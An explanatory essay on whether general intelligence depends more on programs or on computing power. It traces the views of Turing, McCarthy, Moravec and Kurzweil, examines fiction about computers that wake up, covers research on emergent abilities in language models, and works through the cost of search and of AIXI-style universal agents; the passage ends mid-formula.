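# Is Intelligence a Matter of Software or Hardware? Whether More Computing Power Alone Can Produce General Intelligence

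## The claim that intelligence depends on the program more than the machine

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed since the first electronic computers about what keeps a machine from thinking as broadly as a person does. Some think computers are too small or too slow, while others think the problem is the program, and that a faster computer would still get the wrong answer if its instructions were wrong. The mathematician Alan Turing argued in 1950 that the problem was mainly the program, and many of the field's founders agreed. The debate has changed since then, mainly because computers now produce much of their own programming.

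### Hardware, software and the networks in between

Hardware means the physical machine, including its processors, memory and the connections between them. Software means everything that tells the machine what to compute. An algorithm is a step-by-step method for getting a result, and a program is a set of algorithms in a form a machine can run.

A computer can search for a name in an alphabetical list of a million using a poor program or a good one. The poor program checks each name in turn from the top, which takes about 500,000 checks on average. The good program checks the middle name, discards the half of the list that can't contain the target, and repeats, which takes at most 20 checks. On a machine a thousand times faster, the poor program still takes as long as 500 checks would take on the old machine, so the good program on the old machine is 25 times faster. With a billion names,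 the good program needs at most 30 checks, while the poor one needs about half a billion on average.

The example overstates the case for software, because somebody had already sorted the list. For most hard problems, nobody knows a shortcut that always works, so programmers use heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing the best answer. For example, a route planner may first try the roads that point towards the destination. It usually finishes quickly but sometimes misses a faster detour.

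Compute is the amount of calculation that a machine does. Engineers usually count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Compute depends on running time as well as hardware, so a slow computer running for a year can do as much calculation as a fast one does in a day. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across most of the range that people can handle, including unfamiliar problems, so a program that only plays chess does not have it, however well it plays.

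Most AI systems today are neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Training sets these weights. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The total amount of calculation is called training compute. Running the trained network once takes far less calculation, which is called inference compute.

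A neural network's weights can be called software, even though nobody writes them, because they determine what job the computer does. Replacing them gives the same computer a different job, and they produce the same behavior when copied to a computer of a different make.

In 1950 a person wrote the program and the machine ran it quickly. Training blurs this division, because engineers write a fairly short recipe and the computer then calculates the rest of the program, which is far larger. Suppose a company makes a network ten times bigger, trains it with much more compute and gets a better result. People who credit the hardware can correctly say that the company changed only the scale, while people who credit the software can correctly say that the weights changed and that the weights determine what the network does.

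Researchers describe such gains with scaling laws, formulas they fit to measurements to predict how a network's error falls as compute, data and network size grow. In a simple version the error is *L = E + A/C^b*, where *C* is the training compute, *E* is the error that would remain however much compute was used, and *A* and *b* are constants from the fit. If *b* were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the part of the error above *E* by about 11 percent. But the constants depend on how the network is designed and trained, so a better method can change them.

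### Three claims that people run together

The **hardware claim** is that enough computing power yields general intelligence by itself, or with only trivial software. "Trivial" must refer to what people have to devise, because the weights of a large network are not trivial. The **programming claim** is that hardware is already adequate, or soon will be, but the right program is missing. The **understanding claim** is the stronger claim that nobody can make the right program until people understand what intelligence is and how it works. The physicist David Deutsch has defended a strong form of the understanding claim.

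Either the second or the third claim could be true without the other, though they sound alike. If an ordinary laptop could run a human-level mind and somebody found the program by blind trial and error, the programming claim would be true and the understanding claim false. The reverse would hold if building such a mind took both a full theory of intelligence and machines a million times faster than ours.

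The hardware and programming claims could both be true, even though they look like opposites, if a crude program would be enough on a gigantic computer and a clever one would be enough on a desktop. Both could be false if intelligence requires a good program and much bigger machines than we have. So someone who shows that raw speed is not enough has not shown that present machines are fast enough, or anything about whether understanding must come first.

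### Turing's estimate and McCarthy's test

Turing (1950) concluded that the problem of building a machine that could play his imitation game was "mainly one of programming". In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Estimates of the brain's storage at the time ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing inclined to the lower values and thought that the brain used most of its storage for visual impressions. He said that he would be surprised if the game took more than 10^9 binary digits, at least against a blind opponent. That is about 125 megabytes, half of the figure he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Engineers could already build a store of 10^7 digits. He doubted that machines needed to run faster, since some of their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

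He also estimated the labour. He himself produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job, provided that they threw nothing away. (At that rate they would write about 10^9 digits, enough to fill the whole store.)

Ordinary desktop computers passed Turing's storage estimate of 125 megabytes during the 1990s, but no program of that decade played an unrestricted imitation game well. This is what one would expect if programming was the obstacle, or if Turing's estimate was a thousand times too low. We cannot tell from the dates alone which explanation is correct.

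Turing preferred another approach to the plan with the sixty workers, which was to write a program that resembled a child's mind and then educate it. The experimenter would build one such child machine, see how well it learned, then try another and keep the better one. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped it would go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil. Turing thus held the programming claim but rejected much of the understanding claim, since his plan requires somebody to know enough to write the child program but doesn't require anybody to know how the adult one works.

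Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) also made the programming claim in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the document that gave the field its name. They granted that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had. They also started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. That leans towards understanding intelligence before building it, although the proposal does not rule out another order.

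John McCarthy, the first signatory of the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, still held half a century later that intelligence depended more on the program than the machine. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that, in his opinion, the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that programs had plenty of speed and memory but could do only what their designers understood well enough to put in. They had some abilities of teenagers but still lacked some that two-year-olds have. He noted that other people thought much faster machines were needed as well as new ideas.

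From this he concluded that whenever people outperform computers at a task, or computers need a great deal of calculation to match people, the designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. His example was chess, where programs played at grandmaster level but used huge amounts of calculation in place of understanding.

McCarthy's test is useful, but it assumes that a mechanism needing less computation exists. If the brain itself does a huge amount of calculation when it recognises a face, a computer may simply need to do the same. McCarthy took the chess programs that reached grandmaster level as a sign of ignorance, which they may well have been, but they also show that designers who lack understanding can succeed if they have enough computing power. The test therefore supports only the claim that people cannot build intelligence efficiently without understanding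 it, which is weaker than the understanding claim that they cannot build it at all.

### Who has held the hardware claim?

*One Half a Manifesto*, published on the website Edge in September 2000 by Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, attacked colleagues who expected computers to "become smart as they become fast", including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec. Lanier accepted Moore's Law, which he gave as a doubling of speed for a given cost about every year and a half, but he thought that software had not kept up. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop was far faster but had to run overnight, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks, and partly because doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work.

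Kurzweil, an inventor famous for his charts of exponentially growing computing power, rejected the claim that more computing power alone can produce general intelligence. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied to Lanier that sufficient hardware was a "necessary but not sufficient condition", and he gave the philosopher John Searle the same answer in The New York Review of Books. His plan for the software was to copy the brain's methods. He expected detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, and pointed to Lloyd Watts, who had already modelled more than a dozen regions that process sound.

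Kurzweil also addressed the worry that such a program would be too complicated for anyone to write. He estimated that the human genome holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information, while a description of the brain's connections would take about a million times more than the genome contains, so growth and experience must supply the difference. His argument is close to Turing's idea of a child machine, but adds biological estimates.

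His evidence for progress in software is weaker. In 1985, he wrote, $5,000 bought a speech recognition package with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and by 2001 $50 bought one with 100,000 words and better accuracy. But the later package ran on a much faster computer, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain belongs to the program. (Lanier's laptop has the same trouble in reverse, since the new machine had far more to index.)

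In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, the roboticist Moravec (1976) compared AI to early aviation, where weak engines had made flight difficult: "With enough power anything will fly." He compared computers with the visual system and concluded that the machines of the day were about a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems. He also asserted that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, and that the only obstacle was the computing power needed to run them.

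Even so, Moravec called power "an essential ingredient", which implies that others are needed. Much of the essay is about what programmers could do with more power, such as running competing schemes and comparing them instead of having to work out in advance which ones needed little enough computing to try. He estimated that a vision program in interpreted Lisp, a convenient but slow programming language, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines as the same program in hand-tuned machine code, but would take less time to design. On this view, more hardware reduces the work of programming, but somebody still has to write the program.

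In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would reach human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he called Moravec's statement about brute-force solutions "simply false". By Moravec's own numbers, fully processing one large picture should take about 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy argued that if a brute-force program for vision existed, Moravec could therefore have demonstrated it, though slowly.

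The objection is good because a slow machine can still show that a program works. Moravec's best answer would be that nobody writes such a program correctly the first time, and a researcher who waits two days for each attempt will not make many. That answer would defend the value of computing power but give up the hardware claim. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in computing power.

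Moravec never accepted the programming claim either. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1978 revision of the essay, he wrote that early AI researchers commonly worried about the size of their machines, but that the field later dropped the subject out of wishful thinking and fear for its funding. The Dartmouth proposal's admission that machines might be too small is consistent with the early worry he describes. His explanation of why the field dropped the subject is one participant's account, and the programming claim could be true whatever people's motives were for believing it.

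In his later essay *Ripples and Puddles*, he found it plausible that existing hardware was sufficient for reasoning but "preposterous" that it was sufficient for sensing, because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second. The essay also describes a way to build intelligence without first understanding how it works. Given good models of single neurons and a wiring diagram of a brain, engineers could simulate the whole brain. The wiring diagram would itself be a large amount of software.

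So none of these writers claimed that hardware alone is enough for intelligence, although others may. A related and more serious modern view is that existing learning methods will be sufficient, given enough compute and data. People who hold this view accept that intelligence needs a program, and disagree with others only about how much of it is still missing.

### What the evidence can decide

Stories and thought experiments are good at exposing assumptions, such as the belief that size alone would produce intelligence, but they cannot show whether those assumptions are true. Mathematics can settle more, but only about extreme cases. A proof may show that a simple program would behave intelligently given unlimited time, or that trying every possibility would take longer than any machine could run, while leaving open what a good program needs on a real computer.

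Experiments that change the program while keeping the machine fixed, or the reverse, come closest to testing the claim directly. They measure gains on particular tasks, over the range the experimenters could afford to test. Released AI models cover a far wider range, but their makers tend to change the chips, data and method at the same time, so researchers have to use statistics to estimate how much each contributed.

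The human brain proves that a certain amount of hardware is enough for general intelligence, given the right program, but it does not show what that program is or how little hardware would be enough. The history of the field matters more for the claim that building intelligence requires understanding it. A capable system whose builders could not explain it is a counterexample for the task it performs, but not necessarily for general intelligence. Models of research progress can be used to estimate whether software could keep improving on a fixed stock of machines, and the results depend heavily on how far good ideas can replace large experiments. Expert opinion is the least direct evidence, but some forecasts can be checked because their dates have passed.

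## Stories in which a computer becomes intelligent by growing

Science fiction writers have come much closer to the hardware claim than Kurzweil or Moravec did. In a common plot, engineers build a big computer for a routine or military job, enlarge it or connect it to other machines, and one day find that it has a mind. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction classes such minds as emergent, meaning that the whole system has a property that none of its parts has. Writers in the 1940s often didn't give even that much explanation. The Games Machine in a 1945 serial by A. E. van Vogt, which assesses people for jobs, has intelligence and a will of its own simply because someone managed to build it.

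### What sets off the change

The most detailed case is Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (reissued in 1997), which first appeared as a magazine serial in 1965 and 1966. The authorities on the Moon install a computer to steer unmanned freighters. This takes less than one percent of its time, so they give it more work and keep adding hardware, including banks of memory, "associational neural nets" and boxes that let it control other computers. The narrator, a repairman who calls the computer Mike, puts the human brain at about 10^10 neurons. By its third year Mike has more than one and a half times that number of "neuristors", the artificial equivalent, and wakes up. The only general principle the narrator offers, which he attributes to psychologists, is that a brain automatically becomes self-aware once it has enough associational paths.

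Mike has more than size, though. His makers designed him from the start to give tentative answers when he lacked data, and he learns. He reads everything he can get, and he analyses 3,207 riddles to compose one himself. When Mike asks how jokes that stay funny differ from jokes that are funny only once, the repairman can't define the difference. He offers instead to take home a hundred of Mike's jokes and mark which kind each one is, so that Mike can work it out from what a programmer today would call labelled training data.

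In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", which *Playboy* published in the mid-1960s, the world's telephone network "comes alive", in the words of The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers*. Fredric Brown had already used the idea on a larger scale in "Answer" (1954), where people link all the computers in the universe and create something alarmingly greater than the sum of them.

The cause is harder to identify in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), about a computer that controls American nuclear missiles. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jones, D F*, Colossus exchanges information with its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and soon afterwards gains consciousness, which suggests that the connection was responsible. But in the publisher's description, Hachette Australia's *Colossus*, Colossus asks to talk to Guardian before the exchange, although its designer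 thinks it shouldn't be able to ask for anything. By then it is also processing data over 100 times faster than he expected. The extra speed might be the cause of this independence or just another symptom of it.

The *Terminator* films explain how Skynet, a defence computer, becomes intelligent in a few lines of dialogue. In the first film (1984), a soldier from the future says that people had connected it to everything and trusted it to run everything, and then "they say it got smart". In the second film, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns rapidly and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Engineers copy its revolutionary processor from the remains of a robot that Skynet itself sent back in time, so nobody in the story invents the design. By the third film, the writers had moved Skynet's mind from hardware to software, making it a program spread over thousands of servers with no central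 machine to destroy, but they had changed little else about how it becomes intelligent.

### Why "it emerged" explains so little

In each story, a machine gains more of some component, such as neuristors or telephone connections, and then acquires abilities such as planning, joking or wanting things. Adding components can produce these abilities only if some process also changes what the components do in a useful direction. A telephone exchange receives a number and closes the switches that lead to it. If engineers build ten times as many exchanges, people can make ten times as many calls, but each switch still follows the same rule, even after a call reaches the wrong house.

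Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, made a similar comparison in an early comment about the Web, which Elon University has preserved. Neurons, people and web documents all exist in enormous numbers and can form random associations. He observed that neurons seem to work as a team and people partly do, but that the documents "just sit there". He then imagined documents that could move around and interact, and asked whether anyone would bet much on them making sense as a whole.

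Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, attacked this use of the word "emergence" in a 2007 essay, *The Futility of Emergence*. He accepted saying that one thing emerges from another if the claim came with a detailed model of the second thing. The pressure of a gas emerges from moving molecules, for example, and physicists can calculate how much it will rise if they heat the gas. He objected to treating "emergence" as the explanation itself. His test is to delete the word, or replace it with "magic", and see whether the sentence predicts anything different. "Mike's mind emerged from his neuristors" predicts no more than "Mike's mind came from his neuristors". An engineer couldn't use it to work out whether the change should come at a billion neuristors or a trillion, or why it should produce a sense of humour and not a fault in the freight schedule. The theory would also have fitted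 if Mike had never woken up, since one could say that he was not yet complex enough.

This is a good objection to the explanation, but it does not prove that the event is impossible. People often observe things before they can explain them. Without an explanation, though, the evidence has to come from observation, and there is none here because Mike is fictional.

Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, that a novelist picks the outcome that makes a good story, so the outcome is not evidence of what would really happen. Readers who know this may still start from *The Terminator* and ask how the real future will differ from it, though they have no reason to start there.

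John Lees's *An Esoteric Ethical Excursion*, a 1977 essay in a book from the magazine *Creative Computing*, shows how this happens. Lees had volunteered to review Heinlein's novel but ended up forecasting the arrival of intelligent robots. He noted that science fiction writers had predicted nuclear power, lasers and communications satellites, though he admitted they had also made many worthless predictions. His machine was a board covered with microprocessors, crumpled around a block of fast memory so that every processor was equally close to the memory, and placed in a strong sphere filled with coolant. He described the result of switching it on as "Presto Chango!"

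Lees did worry that he could not see how to program a real computer to obey the first of Isaac Asimov's three laws for fictional robots, which forbids them to harm people. So he thought someone would have to program a computer to be kind, but that intelligence would come with the wiring. If nobody knows how to make a machine understand "harm", it is hard to see how it would already understand everything else.

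The stories also tend to treat self-awareness as the moment when a machine becomes intelligent. Mike is already calculating trajectories before he becomes self-aware, and he mainly gains a personality. General intelligence is different from self-awareness, and a machine might have either without the other. Deutsch has criticised the Skynet idea for confusing them.

### Speeding up a weak mind

Heinlein didn't think much of speed, though some people who doubt that size is enough still expect it to help. His narrator mentions a computer on Earth that is a tenth of Mike's size and answers almost instantly, but wonders why it matters whether a correct answer takes a millisecond or a microsecond.

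The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the best-known argument against relying on speed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and to consider whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Presumably it would not, since lack of time isn't what keeps a dog from learning algebra in ten years. Vinge still expected machine intelligence to surpass people, and he listed large computer networks "waking up" as one way it could happen. He added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before running it fast, which makes the rewiring the important step.

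The argument depends on what limits the mind. Some problems are beyond a dog however much time it has, but some programs have no such limit. A program that tries every combination of a lock will eventually open it, and on a faster machine it may do so before the guard returns. The dog argument therefore shows that speed isn't enough for some programs, but it leaves open whether speed would be enough for some other simple program.

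In a 2021 essay for *The New Yorker*, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang extended the doubt to human-level minds. He questioned whether intelligent systems have a "knob" that somebody could turn to make them more intelligent, and he thought hardware speed was the candidate people mentioned most often. A program as capable as an average human programmer but a hundred times faster would do a century of work in a year. Chiang calculated that at a thousand lines of code a day, it could nearly write Windows XP, producing about 36 million lines to the operating system's reported 45 million. But designing an AI more intelligent than itself would take a research breakthrough, and he saw no guarantee that an average programmer would make one in any amount of time.

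Chiang's argument depends heavily on his choice of an average programmer working alone. Anyone who has one capable program can copy it. A thousand copies of a good researcher, each running a hundred times faster than a person, would do 100,000 years of work in a year, and they could divide up the problems and check each other's results. Chiang thought that human civilisation improves its own abilities through many people building on one another's work, and he gave no strong reason why a large group of programs couldn't do the same. The real gain would be smaller, because faster computers can't speed up every part of a project. If a tenth of a project is spent waiting for something like a chemical reaction, then doing the rest a hundred times faster makes the whole project only about nine times faster, though that is still a large gain. But this assumes a program that can already do research,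 so it supports the value of hardware only after somebody has solved the programming problem.

### Abilities that nobody programmed

The best defence of the stories comes from large language models, neural networks that companies train to predict the next piece of a text. These models can translate, do arithmetic and explain jokes, although their builders don't write a separate program for each task. In *Tim Berners-Lee on why we shouldn't be afraid of AI*, Berners-Lee now describes this in terms that recall Clarke's telephone network. He says that a network trained on a vast portion of human knowledge, with about as many connections as a brain has neurons, starts to develop emergent abilities that surprise its creators. (A brain has thousands of connections for each neuron, so he is comparing different things.) Unlike the telephone story, his account includes training and data as well as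 size.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, started a long dispute about such abilities. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of its examples is a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes, then their scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, which on a chart looks quite like Mike waking up.

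Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the model's score is *p*^5. When *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3 percent to 17 percent to 59 percent. The model has improved steadily, but its score starts near zero and then seems to leap. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers in arithmetic, the sharp rise became a smooth one. They also produced apparent leaps in image-processing networks just by choosing a harsh enough score.

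They had explained much of the suddenness, but the larger models really could do sums that the smaller ones couldn't. Some jumps also remained. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain value, even with smoother scores.

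By 2025 researchers were asking more specific questions than whether emergence was real. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small networks many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, a network either learned a good method or missed it. The odds of learning it rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden breakthrough. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued that a surprising new ability should not count as emergence in the scientific sense unless researchers can find a simpler description of what the system is doing inside. This is close to Yudkowsky's demand for a model. Researchers now disagree about how abrupt the changes are, what causes them and what "emergence" should mean, but none of the main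 camps denies that training produces abilities nobody programmed.

The stories were therefore right that a machine can, as it gets larger, acquire an ability that its makers neither designed nor expected. Many early programmers would have doubted this.

### What training adds

Training also provides the process that the telephone network lacks. It requires an objective, data and a rule for changing the weights. For a language model, the objective is usually to reduce the error −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. The data provide that next text for comparison. In the simplest version of the rule, the computer calculates the slope *g*, which is how quickly the error would rise if a weight *w* increased slightly, and replaces *w* with *w* − *sg*, where *s* is a small step size.

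This explains how a network can learn to add without anyone programming addition. Suppose the training text contains "347 + 285 = 632" and a huge number of other sums. A network that can predict only that a three-digit number comes next spreads its probability evenly over 900 possibilities, so its error is about 6.8. A network that can add might give the right answer a probability of 0.9, for an error of about 0.1. Any change to the weights that makes the network slightly better at sums also reduces the error, so the rule tends to keep it. Researchers may not know in advance which methods a network will learn, or recognise them afterwards, but they do know that training favours methods that reduce the error.

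Extra hardware can help training by allowing more weights and more computation to adjust them. Without training, extra hardware does very little. A new network has random weights and produces nonsense, and giving it ten times as many random weights slows it down without improving its output.

By this standard, Skynet's writers had it learn but left out what it was learning to do. Colossus receives plenty of military data, but we never learn how a wrong answer would change it. Heinlein came closest, because Mike has a library and a friend who grades his jokes. If Mike's designers had also given him a way to adjust himself after each mistake, the extra neuristors could plausibly have made him much cleverer. But the designers would have done the essential programming before anyone added them.

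## What theory says about speed without a good program

Mathematicians can work out how a very simple program would perform on an arbitrarily fast computer. In principle it would do extremely well, but such programs waste so much computation that nobody could build a machine fast enough to run them.

### Any computer can run any program, eventually

In 1936 Turing described a machine that could imitate every other computing machine. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that this works by giving every possible machine a number. The universal machine takes a number *i* and an input *x*, works out which machine has the number *i*, and does what that machine would do with *x*. Ordinary computers are universal in the same way, except that they have limited memory. McCarthy noted that, as a result, researchers who invented new kinds of thinking machine usually simulated them on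 a computer first, and then came to doubt that the new machines were worth building.

Hardware limits how fast a computation runs and how large it can be, but not which functions a computer can compute. Suppose a language model has a terabyte of weights and does 10^12 operations for each word it writes. An old computer that does a million operations a second could write the same words, but it would need almost 12 days for each one and about 50,000 of the 20-megabyte disks of the 1980s to store the weights.

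There are functions that no computer can compute, however fast it is. Turing proved, for example, that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. The physicist Roger Penrose and others have argued from results like this that people can do things computers can't. McCarthy replied that people can't guarantee that they will solve every such problem either.

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a public dispute in December 2025 over whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, held that it is specialised and only looks general to us. People play chess badly, for example, because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that brains and large AI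 models are approximately Turing machines, and that such a system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

I don't think universality can support that much. The old computer with 50,000 disks is also approximately a Turing machine, and it learns nothing until somebody gives it a program that learns. Hassabis's better evidence was that people invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

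### Why a faster search sees so little further

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A program that tries every sequence of moves has to examine about 35^*d* positions to look *d* half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one move by one player. Looking two half-moves ahead means examining 1,225 positions, and looking six ahead means examining about 1.8 billion. Programmers call this growth a combinatorial explosion. On a machine 1,000 times faster, the program can look only about 1.9 half-moves deeper in the same time (ln 1000 / ln 35).

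A method called alpha-beta pruning does much better by skipping moves that can't affect the decision. Suppose the program has found that move A guarantees it a score of 3. It turns to move B, and the first opposing reply it examines would leave it with a score of 1. The program can ignore the opponent's 34 other replies, because B is worth at most 1, which is less than A. It will still choose a move exactly as good as if it had examined everything.

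The saving depends on trying good moves first. In the ideal case, the program considers every option for one player but only the best reply by the other, so the number of positions multiplies only about every second half-move. For an even depth *d*, it examines about 2 × 35^(*d*/2) positions. A thousandfold speed-up then adds about 3.9 half-moves instead of 1.9, so the better program also gains more depth from faster hardware.

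McCarthy thought that beating a world champion by brute force and reliable heuristics took about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, plain search would need more than 500 years to look 12 half-moves ahead. Ideal alpha-beta would need 18 seconds. (Real programs can't order moves perfectly, so they fall somewhere in between.)

The same arithmetic applies to any search through *n* yes-or-no choices, which has 2^*n* combinations. A machine that checks a billion combinations a second would take about 37 years to check every combination of 60 choices. A machine a million times faster could handle 80 choices in the same time, because a million is about 2^20. Neither machine could check every combination of 300 choices in a practical amount of time.

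Nobody knows a method that always avoids exponential time for certain problems, such as finding out whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true together. Computer scientists call many of these problems NP-complete. They suspect that the worst cases need exponential time, but they haven't proved it. People and programs still often solve particular cases quickly, and McCarthy thought neither AI researchers nor complexity theorists had identified precisely which properties of the problems made this possible.

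People can also be too pessimistic about finding a shortcut. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, based on a 2021 talk, Leonid Levin recalled that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had challenged colleagues over how many steps multiplication requires. The school method, which had been used for centuries, takes about *n*^2 steps for two *n*-digit numbers. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a method that takes about *n*^1.58, which for million-digit numbers reduces a trillion steps to a few billion. Andrei Toom then improved on Karatsuba's method.

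### What a short program could do with unlimited compute

The best theoretical case for the hardware claim starts by assuming unlimited compute. A student could then write a perfect chess program in an afternoon, because it would only need to search every possible game to the end. More surprisingly, prediction and planning also have very short solutions under this assumption.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting sequences of 0s and 1s. Imagine feeding coin flips to a universal computer as if they were a program. A particular program *p* with a length of ℓ(*p*) bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ(*p*). The method gives a sequence *x* the weight

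*ξ(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over every program p whose output begins with x*

and predicts the next digit by comparing the weights of the two possible continuations. Suppose we have seen 010101, and pretend that only two programs fit. A 10-bit program prints 01 forever, while a 16-bit program prints 010101 and then nothing but 1s. The shorter program has 2^6, or 64, times the weight, so the method expects a 0 next with probability 64/65.

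This is a formal version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, and it guarantees a limit on the method's errors. If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, the sequence's weight never falls below 2^−100. Each time the method gives the correct next digit a probability of a half or less, the weight falls by at least half. That can happen at most 100 times, even if the sequence goes on forever.

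The computer scientist Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, extended the method from prediction to action. His imaginary agent, AIXI, receives observations and numerical rewards. It considers every program *q* that could be generating its surroundings and that fits everything it has seen so far. It then picks the plan *p* that maximises

*the sum of 2^−ℓ(q) × V(p, q) over every such q*

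where *V(p, q)* is the total reward that plan *p* would earn up to some future date if *q* were true. AIXI takes the first action in the plan, observes what happens and calculates everything again.

For example, suppose two programs fit the past and AIXI must decide whether to press a button. Pressing it earns 1 point under a 10-bit program and loses 10 points under a 12-bit program. The shorter program has four times the weight, so pressing the button has an average value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2. AIXI therefore doesn't press it, even though doing so would earn a point if the simplest explanation were correct.

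Both formulas are short, and neither contains anything about language, physics or faces. So with unlimited compute, something close to the hardware claim looks true. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland suggest in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) that Plato might have discovered the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, if he had had infinite computation to search for good predictors.

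However, Hutter pointed out that unlimited compute makes chess trivial but not driving a car or surviving in the wild, because somebody first has to define those problems. His proposed definition, AIXI, took a good deal of thought about induction and decision-making. Calculation also can't replace missing facts, so nobody can compute next year's share prices from a short formula, however long the computer runs.

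"Unlimited" also has to mean infinite. Some programs run forever without printing another digit, and by Turing's result no method can identify all of them. No computer can therefore evaluate either formula exactly. A computer can produce approximations that eventually settle on the right answer, but its user never knows how close they are.

Sterkenburg considers this fatal to the idea of a universal predictor, following an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence by checking which digit the predictor gives the higher probability at each step and writing down the other one. A computer can generate this sequence, so it has a computable pattern, but the predictor never learns to predict it. Therefore, no program that runs on a real machine can learn every computable pattern.

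The proof is correct, but I doubt it matters much for general intelligence, since people can't learn every computable pattern either. The proof builds its hard-to-predict sequence by running the predictor and contradicting each prediction. The weather doesn't arise that way, though financial markets may come closer.

### The price of trying everything

Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come. AIXItl first searches through every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps only programs that provably never overestimate, so that it doesn't choose an action because of an inflated estimate. On every turn, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved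 that AIXItl does at least as well, measured by these estimates, as any program within the limits that has such a proof.

There are about 2^*l* programs to run, so each decision takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps. If *l* is 100, about the length of a 12-letter word in ordinary computer text, and each program gets a billion steps, one decision takes about 1.3 × 10^39 steps. A supercomputer doing 10^18 steps a second would need 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. In the same time, a machine a million times faster could handle programs of 120 bits, which are only two or three letters longer. These figures exclude the search for proofs, which takes far longer.

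No future hardware will make the method practical. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had done 10^20 operations a second since the Big Bang, together they could have run every program of up to about 390 bits, or 49 letters of text, for only one step. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) likewise objects that even simulating one person's surroundings would need an *l* far too large for anyone to compute 2^*l* steps.

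Levin had found a cheaper way to try everything thirty years earlier. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding a proof or the factors of a number. The computer runs all possible programs side by side, but gives each one a share of the time proportional to 2^−ℓ, so every extra bit of length halves a program's share. It stops when one of them prints an answer that passes the check. As the blog post *Searching for Bobby Fisher* works out, if the best program has ℓ bits, solves the problem in time *T* and needs time *V* for the check, then the search takes at most about

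*2^ℓ × (T + V)*

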